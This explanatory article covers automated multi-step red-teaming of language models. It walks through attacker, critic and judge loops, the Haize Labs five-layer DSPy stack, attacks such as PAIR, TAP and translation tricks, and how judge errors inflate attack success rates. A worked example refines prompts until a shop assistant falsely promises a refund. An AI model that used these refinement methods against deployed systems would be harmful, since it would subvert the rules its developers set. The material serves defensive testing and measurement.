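# Multi-step automated red-teaming pipelines that stack attack and refinement modules

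## What a multi-step red-teaming pipeline is

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. Here, the systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the assistants and agents that companies build on them. An attack is usually text, and a weakness is any text that gets the model to break a rule its developer set. An automated red-teaming pipeline uses other language models to write that text. In a multi-step pipeline, one model writes an attempt, another explains why it failed, and the next attempt builds on that criticism. This cycle repeats for several rounds.

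### Why developers attack their own models

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can check every input before release. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that replied to people on Twitter, and took it down within 16 hours because several hostile users had got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but wrote that it had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this episode and notes that an adversary needs only one attack to succeed, while a developer has to defend against all of them. But the developer can look for faults first and repair them.

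Some chatbot failures happen without an adversary. In November 2022, a customer booking a flight after a grandmother's death asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that the customer could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow, according to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

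Developers pay people to look for such faults, which they do well but slowly. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, estimates that a single domain takes 100 hours or more of expert time. The company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months. It also pays outsiders bounties for the flaws they find. In one bounty program on the classifiers that guard its models against biological misuse, testers put in 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity failure on one of eight test questions and weaker ones on three others, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). A developer who changes the model, its instructions or its filters every few weeks cannot get that much human testing for each version. More human testing might not be enough either. Anthropic's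 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* cite, as a reason for automating, that even hundreds of bounty hunters may not stand in for the most sophisticated attackers.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that may explain the refund policy and open a refund request, but must never promise a refund, because only an employee can approve one. The assistant, together with its instructions and tools, is the *target*, the model or system under test. Promising a refund is one *behaviour*, a specified action the target should not take, used as a test item.

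The *attacker*, a second language model, receives the behaviour and a description of the shop. It first writes a message from a customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle. The target replies that damaged goods may qualify and offers to open a request. The *judge*, which can be a language model, a trained classifier or a simple rule, then decides whether this reply counts as a failure of the target. Here it finds no promise, so the attempt and the reply go to the *critic*. The critic explains that the attempt failed because the customer asked for a decision, which led the target to apply its policy. The attacker uses this explanation to write a second message, in which the customer asks only when the money will arrive. The target answers that it will be in the account within five working days. The judge finds a promise in this reply and records a successful attack, and the search on this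 behaviour ends.

A *round* is one pass of attempt, response, verdict and criticism. *Refinement* means criticising a failed attempt and using that criticism to write the next one. The search above ended in its second round, but it could have run longer, so the tester sets a *budget* for each behaviour in advance. The budget limits queries to the target, tokens (the word fragments that models process) or time.

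The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test items on which the judge records a success within the budget. If the shop tests 40 behaviours with five rounds each, and the judge records a success on six, the ASR is 15%. If the tester had stopped every search after one round, perhaps only two would have succeeded, giving an ASR of 5% for the same assistant and attacker, so an ASR means little without its budget.

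Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, write the loop in two lines. For a test task q and the attempt xₖ made in round k:

τₖ = Exec(q, xₖ),  yₖ = J(q, τₖ) ∈ {0, 1}

cₖ = C(τₖ),  xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ)

Exec runs the target and returns τₖ, the full record of the run. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, this includes its tool calls and the resulting state of its environment as well as its words. J is the judge, and a verdict of 1 stops the search. C is the critic, which produces the criticism cₖ. P is the attacker producing its next attempt, a role Kang and colleagues call the proposer. In their full algorithm, the attacker also sees the history of earlier attempts, the environment is reset to the same starting state before each attempt, and the search ends after K unsuccessful rounds.

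Each of these roles can be a *module*, which is one model call with a fixed role, named inputs and named outputs. The refund example is simplified but realistic. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes planning modules and a conversation module that together test customer-service agents bound by company policy, such as an airline's cancellation rules.

### Fixed lists, one-shot generation and loops

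The phrase "automated red teaming" covers three designs, and a result from one of them tells a reader little about the others.

A fixed list is a stored set of test prompts that the tester sends unchanged to every model. It takes few resources to run, and it lets the tester compare successive versions of a model directly. But it can only find failures that the people who compiled it thought to test for, and Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that static tests like this miss rare failures.

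In one-shot generation, an attacker model writes many test cases, the target answers each one once, and a judge sorts the answers. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to test a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Their attacker, also Gopher, wrote half a million distinct questions from a one-line instruction. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, and no reply influenced a later question. The method can also follow manual testing by human experts. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how specialists first probe a model by hand, then standardise what works, and then have a language model produce hundreds or thousands of variations.

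In a loop, each result changes the next attempt. With a fixed list, the shop's assistant would have received the kettle message, answered it correctly and passed. A one-shot generator might have produced the question about timing among a thousand customer messages. The loop reached it in two rounds because the first reply contained a clue and the critic detected it.

Some systems learn from results without written criticism. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply, so the results changed the model's weights. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because the attacker kept exploiting a single weak spot. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared random combinations of stored requests and tactics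 with a selector that learns from each verdict which combinations to try. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time and the more aggressive version of the selector 45%. The selector received only the evaluator's verdicts, so feedback can help a good deal even without a critic.

Loops introduce their own bias, because an attacker that keeps revising until something works can end up with an input no ordinary customer would type. Rahn and colleagues raise this objection to methods that optimise prompts. Such a result helps show what a determined person could get out of the target, but it is a poor guide to how often the shop's real customers will receive a false promise.

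### Rounds are not turns

A *turn* is one message to the target and its reply, within a single conversation. Each round in the refund example had one turn, but a round can have more. The attacker could have chatted with the assistant for six turns in one round, adapting to each reply, before the judge looked at the conversation. The next round starts a new conversation. The target has no memory of the old one, but the attacker still has the critic's notes on it.

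Some failures only appear over several turns. Perez and colleagues had their attacker hold 4,000 conversations for each method, with up to eight messages from each side. The share of offensive replies tended to grow as the adversarial conversations went on, and a chatbot that had already given an offensive reply was more likely to give another. A pipeline that runs many single-turn rounds would miss this pattern.

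The difference also affects how many queries the pipeline sends to the target. Five rounds of one turn each take five queries, while five rounds of six turns each take thirty. If a report gives only "five steps", a reader cannot tell which count applies.

### From self-criticism to attack loops

The earliest automated attacks on language models used rules to alter existing text. Researchers then began using language models as attackers, with Perez and colleagues among the first. The critic came from two March 2023 papers on improving models' performance on ordinary tasks.

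In *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), a single model drafted an answer, criticised the draft and rewrote it, up to four times and without further training. Across seven tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came early. On a task that required fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first revision, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after the next two. How much the criticism mattered depended on the task. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. When it had to speed up code, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

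Performance on math problems hardly improved because the model could not detect its own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. This is a good reason to keep the judge separate from the critic, because criticism is of little use unless something reliable has first established that there was a failure.

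*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) separates three roles. An Actor attempts a task, an Evaluator scores the result, and a Self-Reflection model responds to a bad score by writing a lesson, which goes into a small memory that usually holds one to three lessons. The environment then resets, and the Actor tries again with the lessons in view. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called AlfWorld, the agent completed 130 within 12 trials, whereas the same agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven. In a separate question-answering experiment, writing a lesson added 8 points over only showing the agent its previous trial. The refund loop has nearly the same structure, with an attacker as the Actor, a judge as the Evaluator, a critic as the Self-Reflection model and the target as the environment.

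Both designs remain in use. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a technique that spends more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds Reflexion as a module in DSPy, a framework for writing programs out of language-model calls, and limits its memory to three lessons.

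Attack loops arrived later in 2023 with PAIR, which revises an attempt over several rounds, and TAP, which also branches and prunes. A program by the company Haize Labs then stacked five *layers*, each an attack module followed by a critic. Kang and colleagues point out that criticism and revision serve the same harmless aim in Self-Refine and Reflexion. In red teaming, by contrast, the attacker tries to make the target break a rule it has been instructed or trained to follow, so the attacker has to overcome the target's resistance, usually without seeing its internals.

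### What a success or a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible. The second round of the refund search shows that this version of the assistant, under these instructions, promised a refund at least once. It does not show how often that would happen, since the same message can draw a different reply another time. The easiest way to estimate the rate is to replay the message a few dozen times.

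All this assumes that the judge was right. Perez and colleagues advise that when a classifier produces many false positives, testers should treat the outputs it flags as candidates and have other classifiers or people confirm them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, applied a strict version of this check. It passed every apparent success to a panel of five judge models and required at least four of them to agree.

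A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Perez and colleagues describe it as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". When they generated questions meant to draw out home addresses, only one reply matched the pattern for an address, and that address was obviously invented. The same method aimed at phone numbers produced 3,206 replies containing a number, out of 100,000. The method could therefore find leaks of this sort, so finding almost no addresses is some evidence of low risk. But the search would have missed an address in a format the pattern did not cover, and any kind of harm the judge had no instructions to look for. The number of attempts also sets a statistical limit on what one can conclude from finding nothing.

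A different attacker may also succeed where the first one gave up. The bounty hunters who spent 430 hours on Anthropic's classifiers found no high-severity failure on seven of their eight questions. Anthropic has since run an automated system on eight bounty questions against three generations of those classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairings and matched it in the other.

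## Setting the test objectives and the judge

Before the pipeline sends its first message, the tester must decide what to look for and how to recognise it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test by its success criteria, the range of goals it covers, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. It also separates the success criteria from the judge, which only approximates them. In the refund example, an employee who knows the shop's policy could settle any disputed reply. The judge is used in place of that employee and will sometimes be wrong.

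### Choosing the behaviours and the attacker's access

Test items do not always match the rule they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another research group had written as violations of large AI providers' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them were counted as successful on the first try, without any attack. Many were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites structure their paid subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had answered it. A high attack success rate on such a list mostly shows that models answer ordinary questions.

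Other behaviours are failures only in some contexts. Anthropic classes activities such as developing a software exploit, which both security professionals and criminals do routinely, as "high-risk dual use". It expects its Fable 5 model to block them until it can better identify legitimate users. A tester who used the same activities to test a model with a different policy would record failures that the model's developer does not consider failures.

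Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend writing the list of behaviours and the scoring rules before testing starts. At their company, Scale AI, which sells red teaming, graders score the request before they see the reply, because a harmless or dangerous reply would change how malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The shop's tests should include legitimate requests too, since an assistant that refuses to discuss refunds at all would pass every test for false promises.

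The tester needs to define the attacker's access just as precisely. An attacker may see only the target's replies, or it may have the model's weights. If the target is an agent, the attacker may be able to write only the user's messages, or it may also plant text in the documents the agent reads. The tester also has to decide whether the target is a bare model or the whole product. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, the study of Anthropic models that used a panel of five judges, queried the models without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Those additions would lower the real success rate.

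### How the instructions change the findings

The attacker also needs a written objective. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. They then ran an experiment to test how much the wording matters.

They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, the next a subtype, and the most detailed a specific harm. The same attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attempts from each of the resulting 45 instruction sets and refined them with PAIR against five open-weight models. A single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash,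 scored the 20,812 usable responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / by subtype / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The results in the first row vary by type of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the ASR fell for harm to autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the most specific version had the highest ASR, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the ASR for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad instruction to 5.3% with the specific one. A broad instruction lets the attacker choose milder requests that the target will answer, so a higher ASR can simply mean an easier test.

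The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others, because Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, while the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which also differ in other ways. The main patterns reappeared when a frontier model served as the attacker and when it served as the target. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. If a pipeline finds few failures of some kind, the instructions may be the reason. The shop should therefore keep its instructions fixed when it compares two versions of the assistant, and try several wordings when it wants to find as many failures as possible.

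### Keyword rules and yes/no classifiers

The simplest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time by this rule, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded how useful the replies were. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

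A trained classifier reads the request and the response together and answers yes or no. A widely used one comes with HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests by Mazeika and colleagues, and is a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained for this task. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses (its recall), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). These figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless responses.

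Gao also prompted three small general-purpose models to act as judges, and they erred in the other direction, with precision between 81% and 94% but recall between 6% and 65%. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply and changed nothing else, between 39% and 88% of the judges' correct verdicts flipped. The classifier's verdicts almost never did. The three models had at most about 7 billion parameters each, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would judge.

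The classifier did much worse on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's, where guessing would score 50%. The two studies are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify. A refinement loop selects replies in much the same way, since it keeps searching until its judge classifies one as a success.

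### Graded rubrics

StrongREJECT, published by Souly and colleagues in 2024, addresses replies that seem to comply but contain nothing useful. A language model decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. Nguyen and colleagues give the scoring formula:

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal. A vague reply rated 2 on both scales gets 0.25, and a reply rated 5 on both gets 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

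A detailed, confident and wrong answer also scores high. Whether that score is a mistake depends on the behaviour being tested. Dangerous instructions do little harm if they do not work, but a false promise of a refund does harm because it is convincing. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count a reply as harmful if the model was willing to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Two judges can therefore disagree while each correctly applies its own definition. A rubric is also not always stricter than a trained classifier. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, a trained classifier (a different one from HarmBench's) counted no successes in 150 cases for an attack based on fictional stories, while the StrongREJECT rubric counted 56.

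A rule such as the shop's needs its own rubric. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes using a language model to turn any objective into five yes/no questions, where "yes" means the failure has happened. For the refund rule, the questions might include "Does the reply tell the customer that money will arrive?" and "Does it treat an approval as already given?" In the refund search, the assistant answered that the money would be in the account within five working days. A keyword rule could miss that reply because it need not contain "refund" or "promise", but the first question would catch it.

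The tester then has to check the rubric against human-labelled replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026) did this for the judge in an attack pipeline, using 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 violations (14.8%). The same judge guides the attacker's search and scores the final result, so its errors affect both.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can filter out some of one judge's false positives. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), attacked the two models with 7,826 harmful requests, or "intents", and passed every apparent success to three judge models, which decided by majority. One judge turned out to confirm 99–100% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so an attack almost always needed only one more vote to count as a success. The revised version,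 *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, added Fable 5.1 and required agreement from at least four of five judges, each from a different company.

The study gives the confirmed success rates and the share of flagged attempts that the panel confirmed. Dividing the first by the second gives the rates before re-examination. PAP, the third attack in the table, rephrases a request persuasively without using feedback.

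| Target | Attack | Before the panel | After the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | PAIR (partial run) | 49% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | TAP | 16% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | PAP | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | PAIR (partial run) | 16% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5 | TAP | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5 | PAP | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | TAP | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | PAP | 10.6% | 7.6% |

Without the panel, PAIR would have looked three times as effective as TAP against Opus 4.8. With it, PAIR came out slightly behind.

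The voting rule can also change how models rank. On the same 6,840 flagged attempts, the most lenient judge, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5% and the strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0%. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have had a higher ASR than Fable 5.1 on the two attacks that both faced in full (10.4% against 9.9%). With four votes required, Opus 4.8 has the lower ASR (5.8% against 8.2%).

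A panel of this kind cannot catch a failure that the first judge missed, because it only receives flagged attempts. It also helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues compared four judges and measured each one's accuracy on the replies that the other three got wrong. Accuracy on these replies fell as low as 17%, from a little over 50% on the whole sample, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. The Anthropic study has no large human audit, only a manual reading of a small sample. Around a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then mostly supplied the content anyway, so an auditor has to read each reply to the end.

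### Checking what an agent changed

When the target is an agent, the judge can inspect the results of its actions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task with a short program that examines the environment after the run, for instance to check whether a transaction went through. Such checks can be very accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model reading the agent's record and screenshots matched them on 95. These verdicts concerned whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had done harm.

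Coded checks can also misjudge attacks. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that AgentDojo, a widely used test set for agents, requires an exact final state, so an attack that makes an agent forward all but one of a user's emails counts as a complete failure. A check can also record a false success if its condition was already true at the start. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives the example of an attack meant to delete a file that does not exist, which would count as a success even if the agent ignored the attack. Running the check once before the agent starts prevents this.

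Some failures leave no trace in the environment. The payment records don't change if the shop's assistant only promises a refund, but they do show a refund issued without approval, whatever the assistant says in the chat. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much each source of evidence adds. One judge read the agent's record of actions and messages, and another used read-only tools to inspect the environment. Of 127 harmful runs on which both gave a verdict, the first caught 76, the second caught 99, and together they caught 109, or 86%. False alarms also rose, from 6 to 15 out of 86 in the one environment with a good supply of harmless runs.

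Giving one judge both sources worked less well, because it investigated less once it had an account of what had happened. It averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge that saw only the environment. Two separate judges, with a person reviewing their disagreements, are better if the tester has the resources for them.

A judge can agree with people on most runs and still miss many of the harmful ones. Setia and colleagues confirmed that the standard judge of OS-Harm, a set of safety tests for agents that operate a computer, agreed with human labels on 84% of 150 runs but caught only 64% of the harmful ones. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with people on 94 of 100 agent runs. If only a few of those runs were unsafe, a judge could reach that figure while missing most of the unsafe ones.

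### How judge errors distort the success rate

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 behaviours and the target fails on 20 of them, all in the first round, so the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. The judge flags all 20, but it also flags 3% of harmless replies. With one attempt per behaviour, it wrongly flags about 29 of the other 980. The reported ASR is 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the recorded successes are false.

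Now the pipeline runs for up to 20 rounds and stops at the first positive verdict. Each of the 980 behaviours gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.456

The judge therefore records about 447 false successes in addition to the 20 real ones, and the reported ASR is 46.7%.

| Rounds allowed | False successes | Reported ASR | True rate |
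|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 4.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 138 | 15.8% | 2% |
| 10 | 257 | 27.7% | 2% |
| 20 | 447 | 46.7% | 2% |

In practice, the judge's mistakes are not independent. If the target gives nearly the same harmless reply every time, the judge will probably repeat its first verdict, and the distortion grows more slowly than in the table. Refinement can make it grow faster, because the attacker builds on changes that brought it closer to a positive verdict, and an attacker trained on those verdicts can learn to exploit the judge. The accumulation of false positives may partly explain why the panel confirmed so few of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8. PAIR ran eight parallel searches of up to 12 rounds for each intent and stopped early on a success, so the first judge had up to 96 chances per intent to mistake a failure for a success.

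If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula can estimate the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the reported rate, q₁ the share of real failures that the judge catches and q₀ the share of harmless replies that it passes. In the one-round example, p = 0.0494, q₀ = 0.97 and q₁ = 1, which gives back the true 2%. But if the tester had measured the judge's false-positive rate as 5% instead of 3%, the estimate would fall just below zero. When real failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes, a small error in measuring the judge overwhelms the result.

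Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This can mislead when harmful responses are rare, because precision depends on how common they are. About 45% of the responses in Gao's sample were harmful, and the HarmBench classifier's precision on that sample was 83.5%. If only 2% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 11%.

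A judge that misses failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored transaction agents in real use and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. When such a judge reports a rate of 0%, the true rate could have almost any value, and only human labels can narrow the range.

False positives are usually the greater danger for a search that stops at the first positive verdict. In an earlier comparison, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 agreed with expert labels 88% of the time and the classifier Llama Guard about 80%, but still chose Llama Guard, partly because it had the lowest false-positive rate. A second judge also helps. With the same 3% false-positive rate and independent errors, it would confirm only about 13 of the 447 false successes.

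That second check should come before the search stops. Suppose a real failure would have appeared in round 10. With a 3% false-positive rate per round, there is a 24% chance that a false alarm ends the search before then. If a panel later rejects the false alarm, the tester will count the behaviour as safe, although a longer search would have found the real failure. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several positive verdicts for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

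## How a five-layer stack of attack and refinement modules works

After choosing the behaviours and the judge, the tester has to connect the attacker and the critic. The simplest way is to alternate attempts and criticisms a fixed number of times. In April 2024, Haize Labs, a company that sells automated red teaming, published a program of this kind. Its *Red-Teaming Language Models with DSPy* (2024) reports that a five-layer stack raised the attack success rate against Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, from 10% to 26%, and that automatically tuning the modules' prompts raised it to 44%.

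Vicuna is a very weak target by today's standards, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The design has lasted longer because other developers have copied it, and it is small enough for a reader to follow every piece of data through it.

### Modules with declared inputs and outputs

The program runs on DSPy, an open-source framework from Stanford. Developers usually build pipelines of model calls from long prompt templates, which they adjust by trial and error. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the framework, proposes that they instead declare what each call receives and returns. For instance, a module that sorts customer complaints would receive a complaint and return a category. The developer adds a sentence or two describing the task, and DSPy writes the prompt. Ordinary Python code passes the output of one module to the next.

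A tester can change one module in such a program without rewriting the others, for example by making it write out a chain of thought before its answer. Because DSPy builds the prompts itself, it can also rewrite them automatically, a step called compiling. According to DSPy's *Optimizers*, compiling can change a module's instructions, the worked examples in its prompt, and the weights of the model behind it. Haize Labs describes automated red teaming as "an autoprompting problem", a search through all possible text for a prompt that makes the target fail. DSPy was an obvious framework to try because it already searches for better prompts.

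### Two kinds of module, repeated five times

The Haize Labs program alternates two kinds of module, Attack and Refine. Dawson, in *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, walks through the code of a two-layer version with the same module names and these inputs and outputs:

| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The behaviour; the criticism of the previous attempt, if there is one | A new attempt |
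| Refine (the critic) | The behaviour; the attempt; the target's reply | A criticism with suggested changes |

Each of the five layers has an Attack module and a critic, for ten modules in total. The Attack modules all start with one set of short instructions and the critics with another, so at first the layers differ only in the data they receive. After tuning, each module can have its own instructions and examples.

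Descriptions of the program differ on when it contacts the target. In the automatically generated diagram in Starlog's *Building Self-Optimizing Red Team Attacks with DSPy*, the modules run one after another and only the final prompt goes to the target, so the critics would have to guess how the target might reply. Dawson's version and the code in skills.sh's *ai-testing-safety*, a guide for AI coding assistants that credits the Haize Labs program, instead send the attempt to the target in every layer, because the target's reply is one of the critic's declared inputs. The original very probably works the same way. Even the text that accompanies Starlog's diagram says that each Refine module analyses the outcome of the previous attempt, which requires that attempt to have been sent to the target.

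Dawson's adaptation returns the last layer's attempt and discards the last criticism, while the skills.sh version uses that criticism to write one more attempt. Both then query the target one more time with the returned prompt, and the judge scores only that reply. For each behaviour, a five-layer stack therefore sends six messages to the target, makes ten or eleven calls to the attacker and critic combined, and calls the judge once.

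### The refund example in two layers

The table below follows the search for a false refund promise through two layers.

| Call | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Behaviour; no criticism yet | Attempt 1 |
| Target | Attempt 1 | Reply 1, which offers to open a request |
| Critic 1 | Behaviour; attempt 1; reply 1 | Criticism 1: the customer asked for a decision, so the assistant applied its policy |
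| Attack 2 | Behaviour; criticism 1 | Attempt 2 |
| Target | Attempt 2 | Reply 2, which states when the money will arrive |
| Critic 2 | Behaviour; attempt 2; reply 2 | Criticism 2 |

The second Attack module doesn't receive the first attempt or the reply to it, so the criticism has to contain any information about them that the module needs. The critic's instructions in Dawson's code ask for suggested edits to the attempt, but a suggestion to drop the last sentence is of little use to a module that doesn't have the attempt. A third layer would have even less information about the first, because the second critic receives only the second attempt and its reply. The attacker could easily return to an idea that has already failed. The algorithm of Kang and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem by giving the attacker the whole history of attempts, but this makes the prompts longer.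 The next section discusses which information helps the attacker most.

The chain also has no judge inside it, so nothing stops the search when reply 2 achieves the goal by promising a refund. Dawson's two-layer version would return attempt 2, and the judge would probably record a success. The skills.sh version would write a third attempt and score only that one. If the third attempt failed, the test would count the behaviour as safe even though the assistant had already promised a refund.

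A tester can prevent this by saving every attempt and running the judge on every reply, as long as they also recheck each positive verdict.

### Tuning ten modules with one score

Haize Labs tuned the stack with MIPRO, one of DSPy's optimisers. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, published a full account of the method two months after the Haize Labs post. Leaving out the answer labels that some other tasks need, its objective is

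Φ* = arg max_S (1/|D|) Σ μ(Φ_S(x))

Here Φ is the program, S is a choice of instructions and worked examples for all of its modules, and D is the set of training items x, which in red teaming are behaviours. The judge gives the score μ, and the optimiser looks for the S with the highest average score over D.

The judge scores only the end result, so when a five-layer run fails, the score does not show whether the first attack was poor or the fourth critic evaluated the reply incorrectly. The number of possible prompts is also unlimited, and testing each new set requires model calls. MIPRO searches for prompts in three steps.

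The optimiser begins by collecting worked examples. It runs the program on training items and keeps the runs whose score reaches a threshold. Each module's input and output in these runs become a candidate example for that module. When a run succeeds in the fifth layer, the optimiser therefore also keeps the first layer's attempt as a good example, although the target resisted it. The step also needs some successful runs to start from, and at the untuned stack's ASR of 26%, about three runs in four would provide no examples.

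Next, a language model writes several candidate instructions for each module, based on a summary of the training items, a summary of the program's code, the collected examples and a randomly chosen tip, such as "be concise".

The last step is to find a good combination of instructions and examples. With five candidate instructions and five sets of examples for each of ten modules, there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations. MIPRO tries one combination at a time on a small random batch of items. A statistical model learns from the scores which choices tend to do well, and MIPRO uses it to select the next combination. MIPRO periodically runs the combination with the best average on the full set, and returns the one that scores highest there. According to DSPy's documentation, the current version, MIPROv2, uses batches of 35 items by default and runs a full evaluation every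 five trials.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. MIPRO did best on five of them, by up to 13 points. None of the tasks involved red teaming, and the largest program had four modules. That program searched Wikipedia for evidence about a claim, and MIPRO raised its score from 25.3% to 39.0%. A random search over worked examples, which left the instructions unchanged, reached 37.2%, so most of the improvement on this task came from adding good examples.

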